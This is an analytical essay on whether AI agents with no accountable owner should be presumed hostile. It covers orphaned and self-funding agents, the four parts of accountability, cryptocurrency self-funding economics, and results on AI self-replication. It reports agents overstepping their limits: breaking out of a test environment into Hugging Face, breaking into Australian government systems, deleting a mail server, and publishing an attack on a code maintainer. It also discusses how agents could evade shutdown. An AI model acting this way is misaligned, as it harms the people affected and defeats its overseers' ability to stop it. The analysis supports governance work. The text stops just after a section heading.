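# Whether an AI agent with no accountable human behind it should be treated as hostile by default

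## What an accountable principal is, and what a hostile default would mean

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and services. Most agents work for a person or an organisation that answers for what they do, but some may not. An agent's owner can die, hide, lose control of it or release it deliberately, and an agent that earns money can then keep paying its own running costs. Security teams use AI systems to guard networks against other AI systems, and they need a rule for handling agents that nobody answers for. One candidate rule, a hostile default, treats such an agent as hostile unless there is evidence otherwise, whatever it is doing.

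### An agent that outlives its owner

Suppose a retired accountant sets up an agent to publish a paid newsletter on tax rules. Each week it collects stories from the web, sorts them by topic and emails them to subscribers. Subscribers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet, which the agent uses to pay for a rented server and the AI model it runs on. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) uses a similar newsletter to argue that nothing insurmountable prevents a business from running indefinitely without human oversight. The agent would keep running even if the record of its ownership disappeared.

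Then the accountant dies, and her family know nothing of the agent. A bank freezes a customer's account when it learns of the death, but anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, and here the agent has the key. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative design work about agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls), Hu and Fangting (2026) point out that nothing on such a ledger marks an owner's death, so payments continue and the program keeps running. The work the owner did without anyone noticing stops, such as occasionally reading an issue and fixing what looked wrong.

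Two years later, the company behind the AI model retires it, and the agent moves to a cheaper one. The new model uses a leaked password to get past a paywall and starts copying articles from a publisher's archive. The publisher's security staff see automated logins from a rented server and want to call someone responsible, but there is nobody to call. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, where an AI that covers its own server costs outlives its owner and causes harm years later, with no responsible person left to find.

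The publisher could block the logins, complain to the hosting company, ask a court for the wallet, or break into the server and wipe it. By then the agent has done something wrong, which may justify some of these steps regardless of who owns it. Under a hostile default, the agent would already have become a target on the day the accountant died, when the newsletter was still what her subscribers had paid for.

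### Agents, principals and defensive AI

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and agents to autopilots, which plan and act with limited oversight. An agent is a model with added access. With a web browser, the ability to run code and some passwords, it can choose a step, look at the result and choose the next one, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains. Kolt discusses the instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It leaves open which platforms the agent may use, whether it may hire other agents, and when it should check with its owner. The agent fills these gaps itself, so an owner can set the goal and still be surprised by what the agent does.

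An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The word comes from the law of agency. Under the definition Kolt quotes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American summary of that law, one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent in the legal sense, so the word applies to an AI agent only by analogy. The analogy fits the accountant well enough while she is alive, but badly after she dies. A human agent's authority generally ends once he learns that his principal has died, but nobody informed the agent that runs the newsletter of the accountant's death.

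Defensive AI here means an AI system that has permission to act against other AI systems to protect people or networks. It might block a suspicious login or, more forcefully, follow an intruder back to its server and disable it there. The need for such defence became clear in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such attacks can move faster than a person can review them, so people have to decide much of the defence's behaviour in advance, including what it does by default when it has little information.

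"Hostile" here means causing, attempting or preparing unlawful serious harm, so that forcible action may be justified. A hostile default infers this conduct from an agent's status, namely that it has no accountable principal.

### The four parts of accountability

An accountable principal is one who authorised the agent, whom others can identify, who can correct or stop it, and whom a court or regulator can hold responsible for what it does. With an ordinary business tool, the same party meets all four conditions, but with an agent, a party may meet only some of them.

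Authorising an agent is different from authorising its acts, and people often confuse the two. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at the request of somebody else, without the owner's knowledge or consent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research public healthcare spending ran into blocks, and broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems. Live Science reports that the Australian government knew whom to blame, and criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it. In both cases the owner had authorised the agent but not the act, and neither agent was ownerless in any useful sense. The reverse case, an agent that nobody authorised but that has a solvent owner who can be found, arises when one agent creates another.

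Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected a contribution from an agent, which then researched him and published an attack on him on its blog. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the human responsible later wrote to Shambaugh anonymously and said that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. So the agent had a principal, who presumably could have switched it off at any time, but Shambaugh could not identify that person.

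An owner can also be publicly known but unable to control the agent. Hu and Fangting describe trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer chip in which an agent can generate its own keys. Nobody can extract those keys, including the person who deployed the agent. Even if she announced the launch under her own name and has money to pay damages, she may be unable to obey a judge's order to stop the agent.

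Answerability fails for more familiar reasons. Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to shipping, where a vessel's owner may live abroad or sit behind a chain of shell companies in a country that will not cooperate. Suing him personally would probably be futile, even though he can recall the ship with one telephone call. Identifying the person behind an agent is therefore not always enough to hold that person to account. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying each act of an AI to a human principal "thin identity", and likens it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. The paper treats this as the necessary first step towards liability, but whether the person should then be liable is a separate question.

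Anyone who drafts a hostile default therefore has to decide how many of the four parts must be missing before it applies. If one is enough, the default covers the sealed agent with the famous deployer and every agent whose owner is outside the local courts' jurisdiction, but if all four must be missing, it covers hardly any agents except orphans.

### How an agent comes to lack a principal

Orphaned agents, such as the newsletter, once had an accountable principal and lost it. Hu and Fangting say this can happen when an owner dies or loses the passphrase that controls the agent, or when the members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (a group that governs itself through votes on a blockchain) drift away until nobody votes. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, compares such an agent to a stray dog: someone once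 set the agent a task, the task is over, and the agent is still running.

An escaped agent is different, because its owner still exists and usually wants it back. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, the policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes "rogue" agents from "self-sovereign" ones, and the July break-in illustrates the difference. OpenAI's agents were rogue because they entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. But the numbers that make up the underlying model never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. An agent that copied itself elsewhere and paid for its own computing could not be stopped this way. Ball thinks such agents are inevitable, and that some will be law-abiding.

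Owners may also deliberately give up control of their agents. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be dangerous. Someone who does this has authorised the agents, may even boast of it, and can be sued, but neither he nor anyone else can stop them.

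The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that agents created by other agents belong to no one, since their makers' owners never asked for them. Fagan disagrees, using a hypothetical company, Parent, Inc., whose AI tool looks for gaps between existing patents and has a general instruction to generate profit. The tool finds some promising inventions, tells nobody, and sets up its own business selling medical software based on them. Fagan argues that the company owns the tool's offspring, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf, and that a court could hold the company liable for the tool's acts even if the company could not have foreseen them. Weinstock worries that after many generations, thousands of layers of agents will report to one another and nobody will be able to connect an act to any person.

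In the last two cases, the agent only appears to lack a principal. Some principals hide behind shell companies or anonymous payments while they direct the agent and take its profits. Others have never registered the agent, perhaps because nobody asked them to. An unregistered agent may still have all four parts of accountability.

Fagan describes three ways an agent can become untraceable. An owner may lose custody of an agent that carries no identifying information. An agent may create another that carries no trace of its parent. Or the owner may design the agent to be untraceable from the start, for instance by having it maintain itself through an anonymous cryptocurrency address. Untraceable is a wider category than ownerless, since an untraceable agent may still have an owner. The three cases also call for different judgments about the people involved. Fagan thinks deliberate concealment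 can indicate misconduct, because the usual reasons for it are to escape liability or tax. Accidental loss indicates carelessness at most. A defender who encounters the agent sees no link to an owner in any of the three cases.

### Absent principals and unknown principals

A defender can observe only that it searched for an agent's principal and found none. How strongly this suggests that the agent has no principal depends on how common such agents are and how often searches fail for agents that do have one.

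Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 100,000 agents have no principal, and that a defender's search for a principal fails for all of these and for 5% of the rest. The search then fails for 4,995 agents that do have a principal, so only about one in fifty of the untraced agents has none. If the search failed for only one owned agent in a thousand, about half of the untraced agents would have no principal. The real proportions are unknown and will change as agents spread, but a defender who treats "not found" as "does not exist" is making an assumption about them, even if unintentionally.

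The Matplotlib affair shows that even an expert with months to think can mistake an agent with an operator for an unowned one, and a defensive system with only a few seconds and a server address would do no better. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Weinstock sorts agents by how closely they are tied to a responsible party and by how dangerous they are. His example of an unowned agent is one that spread false rumours about a person on an open-source project who had rejected its code. This is recognisably the agent that targeted Shambaugh, and its operator had been in touch with him.

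Even if everyone involved cooperates fully, it may be impossible to trace an agent's act to an accountable person. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The FBI later visits him because the agent and its many helpers have routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. The approval came from something that identified itself as a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with a build number nobody recognises. The small agents that probed the router no longer exist. Some person or company very probably stood behind each piece of software, but the act can no longer be traced to any of them.

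A hostile default can also fail by trusting agents that have no accountable owner. Hu and Fangting imagine attackers hiding an owner's death from a registry that is supposed to transfer the agent to heirs. The agent remains "formally owned, actually feral", and whoever holds the dead owner's keys collects its earnings. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks and presents them as its verified human owner. Its paperwork is in perfect order, but nobody can arrange a meeting with the owner. These scenarios are fictional, written to expose weak points in a design, and aren't evidence of how often such things happen. But they show that a hostile default based on visible ownership would let through the agents that put the most effort into their paperwork.

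A principal who has hidden so well that no court could find him, even using all its legal powers, is accountable to nobody, and his agent is for practical purposes ownerless. But most unknown principals are unknown only to the defender at the moment, and a subpoena to the hosting company might produce a name within a month.

### Whether ownerless agents exist in law

Some officials and commentators reject the idea of an ownerless agent. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he would resist describing agents as actors with "wills and desires of their own", according to *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, a Reuters report carried by CNA in September 2026. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that people who reviewed the audit trails of supposedly uncontrollable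 systems found the systems carrying out instructions.

Others have reached the same conclusion by different arguments. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* holds the organisation that deployed an agent accountable, because the agent has no legal personality and cannot absorb liability. Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency* likewise holds people and organisations responsible for the goals they set and the permissions they grant. California has put part of this into law. AB 316, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* describes it, stops a civil defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Fagan adds that existing law requires natural persons at the top of chains of ownership, and that programs do not appear spontaneously, so every agent traces back to somebody's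 work.

Leibo and colleagues predict that requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor will not be enough. Even when a sponsor exists, the owner can argue that he neither controlled nor foresaw the decision that caused the harm, leaving the injured party with nobody to recover damages from. They write that the search for a sponsor fails when owners die or hide behind anonymous companies and decentralised networks, or when an agent is assembled from open-source code written by contributors around the world who had no idea what it would be used for.

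The law is also less complete than Ferguson's remark suggests. AB 316 removes one defence but leaves arguments about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault in place. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee that agents are not independent of their creators, but that hacking laws fit them poorly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* found no settled rule in the summer of 2026 that the laboratory that built an escaped agent must answer for it, though it too argued that automation could obscure the human decision at the start of the chain but never erase it. The rule about natural persons is not fully settled either. Fagan notes that a model US statute lets a limited liability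 company exist for 90 days without any members, and that it is uncertain whether the company must then dissolve.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two claims as one. A human started every chain of agents, which nobody in the debate denies, but it doesn't follow that a living, findable person will answer for a given agent today. Ferguson's view is persuasive for the incidents he had in mind, in which large companies were testing their own models and had the logs. Those incidents have no bearing on an agent whose only owner is dead. The evidence on the other side is also thin, because Leibo and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases and analogies with older law, and cite no harm by an agent whose owner had died.

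For a defender, the legal answer matters less than either camp assumes. A court might well decide that the accountant's estate must pay the publisher, but the judgment would come long after the break-in and would not stop the agent, because the heirs do not have the key. Holding a person liable restores one of the four parts of accountability, but it does not restore the ability to correct the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable legal infrastructure, takes a similarly practical approach. It leaves open whether the law should recognise an agent without a principal as a person, and concentrates on what systems should do when they encounter such an agent.

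### Three strengths of the default

How to respond to an agent with no accountable principal depends first on how strongly that absence should count against it. In its strongest form, the default is a fixed rule that treats every such agent as hostile, even one that has sent only harmless newsletters for ten years. Such a rule is easy to apply and announce, and a machine can follow it without judgment.

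A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The defender concludes from the missing principal that the agent is hostile, unless someone gives contrary evidence. The effect depends on what evidence the defender accepts. If the only acceptable evidence is an owner, the presumption is a fixed rule for ownerless agents, since they can never produce one. If a clean record is enough, the accountant's agent could rebut the presumption, provided that somebody presents the record. Presumptions work tolerably in court because a party with something to lose turns up to contest them, and an ownerless agent has no such party. A subscriber or the hosting company might speak for it, or the agent might speak for itself, and a defender would have to decide in advance whether to listen.

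In the weakest version of a hostile default, the missing principal is one piece of evidence that the defender weighs together with what the agent is doing, what it can do and what it has access to. Strictly, this is no longer a default. The framework that Weinstock developed with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain is near this end. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* traces it to medieval English practice, which tolerated foxes but exterminated wolves because wolves were dangerous, although neither had an owner. The three recommend regulation that keeps dangerous ownerless agents away from anything they could damage, and do not necessarily want them eliminated as wolves were. The article then presents the July break-in at Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, which is a mistake because those agents had an identifiable owner. People who are alarmed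 by what an agent does can easily conclude that nobody owns it, just as people applying a hostile default conclude from the lack of an owner that the agent is dangerous.

### What a defender may do, in order of force

In the law of war, a "legitimate target" is something a soldier may attack. Applied to an ownerless agent, the term covers very different treatments, so a person who agrees that the agent is a legitimate target may be accepting any of those listed in this table.

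| Response | What happens to the agent | What "target" means |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse service | A bank, shop or platform turns it away, and it runs on elsewhere | A customer that a business may decline |
| Trace and notify | Someone looks for the owner or the host and reports the problem | The subject of an inquiry |
| Freeze funds | A court or payment company stops its money from moving | A holder of assets that others may lock |
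| Suspend | The host stops it and keeps its data, so that it could resume | A process that someone may halt for a time |
| Take into custody | A court, trustee or new owner takes over its keys and code | Property that others may seize and manage |
| Destroy | Someone deletes it and every copy they can reach | An enemy |

The first row needs very little justification. Weinstock suggests that a banking website might admit only agents with the equivalent of a dog collar identifying an owner, or that a shop might let agents browse but not buy. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and makes refusal a fixed rule. An agent set up to act on its own behalf cannot register, and one that has become detached from its principal loses its authority when its credential expires or when it breaches its "call-home" clause for too long. Every participating system then refuses it. This rule applies the default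 in full, because it condemns the agent on status alone, but it uses the least force, because it only denies the agent access.

Tracing does nothing to the agent, but it intrudes on its owner, who may be innocent and have good reasons for staying private. Freezing the funds of an agent that pays its own running costs has much the same effect as switching it off, only a few weeks later. Even this need not be permanent on a blockchain. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent there goes bankrupt rather than dying, and that anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet. Ball would use blacklisting and asset freezes against agents that commit crimes. He would let lawful agents trade even with no accountable human behind them, but would bar these agents from buying houses or operating bulldozers.

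For the higher rows, who acts matters as much as what they do. A hosting company that suspends the newsletter agent is switching off its own machine, very likely under a contract that allows it. If the publisher's defensive AI broke into that machine to suspend the agent, that would be the kind of unauthorised access that hacking laws forbid. The agent's lack of an owner would not excuse the break-in, because the hosting company owns the server. Custody generally requires an authority that can order it. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court might "arrest" an agent's core software, as courts arrest a ship whose owner stays away.

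Defenders may be unable to destroy the agents they most want to destroy. Hu and Fangting note that an agent cannot be eradicated if it runs on infrastructure built so that nobody can shut it down, and they expect control to come instead from currency issuers freezing funds and services refusing to deal with it. An agent on an ordinary rented server is easy to destroy, but a mistaken deletion is permanent. If the accountant's daughter finds the newsletter in her mother's papers a year later, she can still restart or shut down a suspended agent and claim whatever is in the wallet, whereas deleting the agent may have destroyed the only copy of the key.

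## Agents that pay for their own running

The accountant's newsletter survived her because its subscribers kept paying and the agent kept paying its bills. Most agents would stop much sooner, because they run on an account that somebody else pays for, and the account closes when that person's credit card expires. An agent can outlast that person only if it can hold money, find someone willing to sell it computing, and cover its costs from income or savings.

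### Money without a bank account

Banks must check who their customers are, so an agent can use a bank account only if a person or company has opened it. A cryptocurrency wallet has no such requirement. Anyone can send money to its public address, and whoever holds its private key, a long secret number, can spend from it. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that a payment was authorised with the right key, but they cannot detect whether a person or a program used it. *On the Day They Experience* (Hu and Rong, 2025) treats custody of the key as ownership of the money and compares an agent's spending on computing to a metabolism.

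An agent "with its own wallet" may still be under somebody's control, because the developer may have kept a copy of the key. Wu (2026) reports in *Where AI meets blockchain* that a typical autonomous agent controls its own wallet, but that most come with preset spending limits and a list of approved actions. Because agents need predictable prices, they mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens whose issuers try to hold the price at one dollar. Some issuers can freeze these tokens, so a company may still have some control over an agent's money.

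An agent with cryptocurrency can already buy most of what it needs to keep running, at least in small quantities. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, points to existing services that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Some cloud companies also rent out computing and storage on similar terms.

Judging by Wu's figures, this market is thinner than it looks. io.net, a network that pools computing from many independent owners, lists 327,000 devices, but only roughly 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Chutes, another such network, pays its suppliers 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earns from customers, so an agent that runs there benefits from a subsidy that may not last. Many crypto services also depend on the large cloud companies. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the exchange Coinbase and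 several other platforms went down within minutes, while the blockchains kept running. An agent hosted on that cloud could have stopped running even though it still had all its money.

### What makes an agent self-sovereign

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that keeps itself going by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without needing ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties. Operational independence means it can use tools, run programs and deal with services without real-time supervision. Resource autonomy means it can obtain, manage and use enough money or computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive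 capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

This definition allows the agent to have an owner. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and sends its developer a share of any surplus above a threshold. In another, all the copies draw on one shared wallet, and the developer can hinder them by withdrawing the money. The developer gives up both control and profit only in a third arrangement, where each copy keeps everything it earns. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier, because developers have more reason to build an agent that pays them. If so, many early self-sovereign agents will have a living person who collects the proceeds, and an investigator may be able to trace the payments to that person.

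The same paper arranges agents in four levels, each of which adds one of the four properties.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its passwords |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds money and covers its own costs | The host shuts it down, whatever its balance, or its money runs out |
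| 3. Replication-persistent | Sets up copies of itself on other computers | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear, or conditions change in a way it cannot handle |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies, tools and code | Enough services refuse it at once, or it loses its income for good |

The newsletter agent belongs at level 2. It has money and an income, but it runs on one rented server, which the hosting company could switch off at any time. It also adapted modestly by changing to a cheaper model when its old one was retired, so real agents need not acquire the properties in the order of the table.

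Qu and colleagues claim that no single company or government controls a Level 4 agent, not that the agent is unstoppable. It still has to buy computing and sell something. They argue that central control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. That is probably right, but how common they are matters a great deal when choosing a default.

### Breaking even and staying ahead of removal

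An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a month, is at least as large as its operating costs over the same period. Qu and colleagues write the condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs are C_inf for running the AI model, C_tool for outside tools and data, C_cloud for servers and storage, C_tx for transaction fees, and C_retry for failed attempts.

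Suppose the newsletter has 80 subscribers who each pay $5 a month, so the agent takes in $400. All the figures in this example are invented except the model's price. Each month the agent reads 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) and writes 1 million. It uses Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model from Anthropic. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, gives the model's November 2026 price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the agent's monthly use costs $120. Tools cost another $50, the server $40, transaction fees $10 and failed attempts $30. The total is $250, which leaves the agent with $150 a month to save.

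If half the subscribers leave, revenue falls to $200 and the agent loses $50 a month. But if it has saved $1,200, it can run for another two years. An agent with a large enough gift or windfall could run for decades without earning anything. Meeting the break-even condition therefore means that an agent can run indefinitely, but failing it does not mean that the agent will stop soon.

Under the second condition, an agent's line survives if new copies appear faster than hosts and defenders remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten copies of an agent are running, three new ones start each week and hosts remove two. The total grows by one a week and reaches 62 after a year. If better detection lets hosts remove four a week instead, no copies remain after ten weeks. So an agent's persistence depends partly on how quickly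 other people respond, and it can change from one year to the next.

The two conditions also constrain each other. The newsletter agent's monthly surplus of $150 would not cover the $250 that a second full copy costs to run, so the copy would have to find its own customers. A second newsletter about the same tax rules would mostly compete with the first.

### The agents that have existed

Programs that pay for their own running are older than the current AI models. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024), in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, describe one they ran in 2022 on an Ethereum test network. They wanted to build artificial agents that live for themselves rather than serve as tools for people. But money on a test network has no value, so the experiment could not show whether such a program would survive among real customers.

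The best-known AI example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot made by Andy Ayrey. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, describes Ayrey as a performance artist and independent researcher. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he adapted an open model from Meta, using conversations with a version of Claude, and gave it limited autonomy to post on X. Some of the bot's posts inspired a joke cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, and by October 2024 some people were calling the bot the first AI millionaire.

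Hu and Rong's account of where the money came from weakens their claim that this proves digital assets can fuel autonomous agents. The bot asked for a wallet, received donations (including, according to a TechCrunch report they cite, $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen) and grew rich on the joke token. None of this was payment for work, and another bot could hardly plan on repeating it. Truth Terminal had plenty of money to keep running, but it also had a publicly known maker who had given it access to X and could presumably revoke that access. X could also have closed the account. Ayrey told Walker that the bot has claimed to be sentient, a forest, a god and Ayrey himself, so its statements are poor evidence of how independent it was.

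*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that went further in removing the developer's control. The X passwords and wallet key for an agent called tee_hee_he were generated inside a sealed area of a computer chip, so no developer could act as the agent while it ran. The designers had included a timed recovery window, so the loss of control was deliberate and temporary.

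Spore.fun, launched in 2024, combined sealed keys with reproduction. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) credits it to Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, a company that provides sealed computing. Each agent issues a token, and when the total market value of its tokens reaches about $500,000, the agent can produce two "children". Holders of the parent's tokens vote on what the children will be like. Agents that perform badly die out. Hu and Fangting report that researchers observing the system saw agents survive and go extinct under market pressure, exploit the rules of the platforms they used, and diverge in behaviour from one generation to the next.

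*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* says that no human could reach in and stop these agents. That may be true of the sealed chips, but people could still cut the agents off from outside. The agents needed buyers for their tokens, social media accounts and machines to run on, and human votes shaped their offspring. A market value of $500,000 is the latest price multiplied by every token that could exist, not revenue, and the agent could never sell them all at that price. Qu and colleagues count Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial cases. They note that most such systems depend on a single source of income, usually joke tokens, which a change in one platform's policy could end.

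An agent running on OpenClaw, a program people use to run their own agents, also reportedly used bitcoin to fund a second agent. This resembles, on a smaller scale, Fagan's Parent, Inc., whose software set up a business that nobody had asked for. Ordinarily a user starts an OpenClaw agent and can shut it down. Whether that user could also stop the second agent depends on who held its passwords, though its host certainly could. The payment alone does not show that the first agent earned the bitcoin. If the user supplied it, a human was indirectly funding the second agent.

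In all these cases a person or company started the agent, and somebody could still have cut off its money, accounts or machines. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. Nobody has a good count of partly self-sovereign agents, and Wu finds that there is hardly any data for measuring agents' activity on blockchains.

### What agents can earn by working

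AI agents have quickly become better at the kind of ordinary work that could earn them money. Qu and colleagues support their doubts about self-funding with a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance jobs. That was the best result when the test appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, almost twice the score of the next model, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026). An estimate still based on the 2.5% figure would be far too low for what an agent could earn.

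Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including logos, reports, sound effects and architectural drawings. The median project had cost $200 and taken a person 11.5 hours. Expert reviewers compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

By a rough calculation, an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time earns about $83 for each $200 job it attempts, if clients pay nothing for work they reject. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on a project, and let Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, spend up to $150. An agent that spent $50 on each attempt would make a profit, but one that spent $150 would lose money. The average project was worth about $630, much more than the median, so an agent that chose its jobs well might do better. It could keep to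 the kinds of work where AI already succeeds, such as sound editing, images and reports.

The calculation leaves out most of what makes freelancing hard. The researchers gave the models a written brief and all the necessary files, so the models did not have to find a client, agree a price, handle complaints or get paid. Scale Labs excluded projects that required direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks in this and two other tests too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

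A self-funding agent needs only one line of work that covers its costs, even if it would make a poor employee. Qu and colleagues cite a man's claim on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running it continuously for a week at that rate would cost $168, leaving $32 of the $200 for other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, and the first is one person's claim, but they suggest that routine work could come close to covering an agent's costs.

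Newer models can also plan a business themselves. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch one that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the writer's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about public works projects before they go out to bid. It then read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and added a marketing plan and prices. The service is much more ambitious than the accountant's newsletter, but it will earn the $20,000 only if enough equipment sellers subscribe.

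### Whether agents can keep themselves running

An agent without a sponsor also has to repair itself and, at the higher levels, copy itself. Qu and colleagues see obstacles to this, as they do to earning, because small mistakes accumulate over long tasks and an agent that rewrites its own instructions can lose abilities it had before. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven earlier models on the separate tasks that make up self-replication, the models were good at obtaining computing resources but struggled to copy themselves onto them and keep access.

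AI models have since become better at copying themselves. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a test in which the success rate of Anthropic's leading models rose from 6% to 81% within twelve months. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) presents results from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities. It concludes that small AI models may be only months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as television boxes. Small models could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The much larger open model GLM-5.2, and models stronger than it, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match that ability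 by the end of 2026. Such an agent would spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but it would be hard to shut down because there would be no central machine to switch off.

Some headlines overstate the result. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on the devices. In the test, GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on them and did not copy itself. The models that would fit still could not complete the whole process. They would also be extremely slow, since fifteen television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about one word every three or four seconds.

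An agent that slow could hardly earn enough to cover its running costs, but it would not need any income, because it would be using other people's hardware and electricity without paying. The break-even condition applies only to agents that buy their computing. An agent that takes it is breaking into other people's property, so a defender who finds one on a television box has evidence of unlawful conduct even without knowing who owns the agent. The newsletter agent, by contrast, had paid for everything it used before it began copying articles.

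### Losing the power to stop paying

A sponsor can shut down an agent by no longer paying for it, and the agent also shuts down if payments lapse because the sponsor has died or forgotten it exists. Self-funding removes this means of control. This matters most for orphaned agents, many of which would otherwise shut down within a month or two, without anyone having to find them or decide what to do.

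A defender can't tell whether an agent has an owner from whether it pays its own bills. A developer may still control an agent that covers its own costs and sends her the profits, and she is an accountable principal if she publishes her name, keeps a password to the server and can pay damages. An agent can also have no owner and no income, and run for years on money a dead owner left in its wallet.

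Self-funding is also weak evidence about what an agent is doing. An agent that commits fraud and one that publishes an honest newsletter can both cover their costs, the second because subscribers who are free to cancel choose to stay. A defender would learn much more from the source of the money than from the fact that the agent has some. Qu and colleagues warn that the search for revenue may lead such agents into crime, but this is a prediction about incentives, and showing that an agent has money doesn't confirm it. Self-funding is a reason to act sooner against an agent that is already doing harm, because its money may not run out. For an agent that only sends out a tax newsletter, it just means the newsletter may continue.

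## The argument that ownerless agents should be presumed hostile

A hostile default would have made the newsletter agent a target two years before it did anything wrong. The best argument for such a rule has five premises:

1. If an ownerless agent causes harm, there is nobody whom the law could have deterred and nobody to pay for the damage.
2. Nobody notices when the agent's behaviour drifts, and nobody corrects it.
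3. The agent has to earn money to keep running, and crime sometimes pays better than honest work.
4. The agent may be able to copy itself, so a defender who waits for proof may lose the chance to stop it.
5. Destroying the agent wrongs no owner, because it has none.

The argument's conclusion is that a defender should presume an ownerless agent hostile and act before it does harm. Most of the material for its premises comes from Qu and colleagues, Hu and Fangting, and Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, none of whom draws this conclusion.

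### Nobody to deter or to pay

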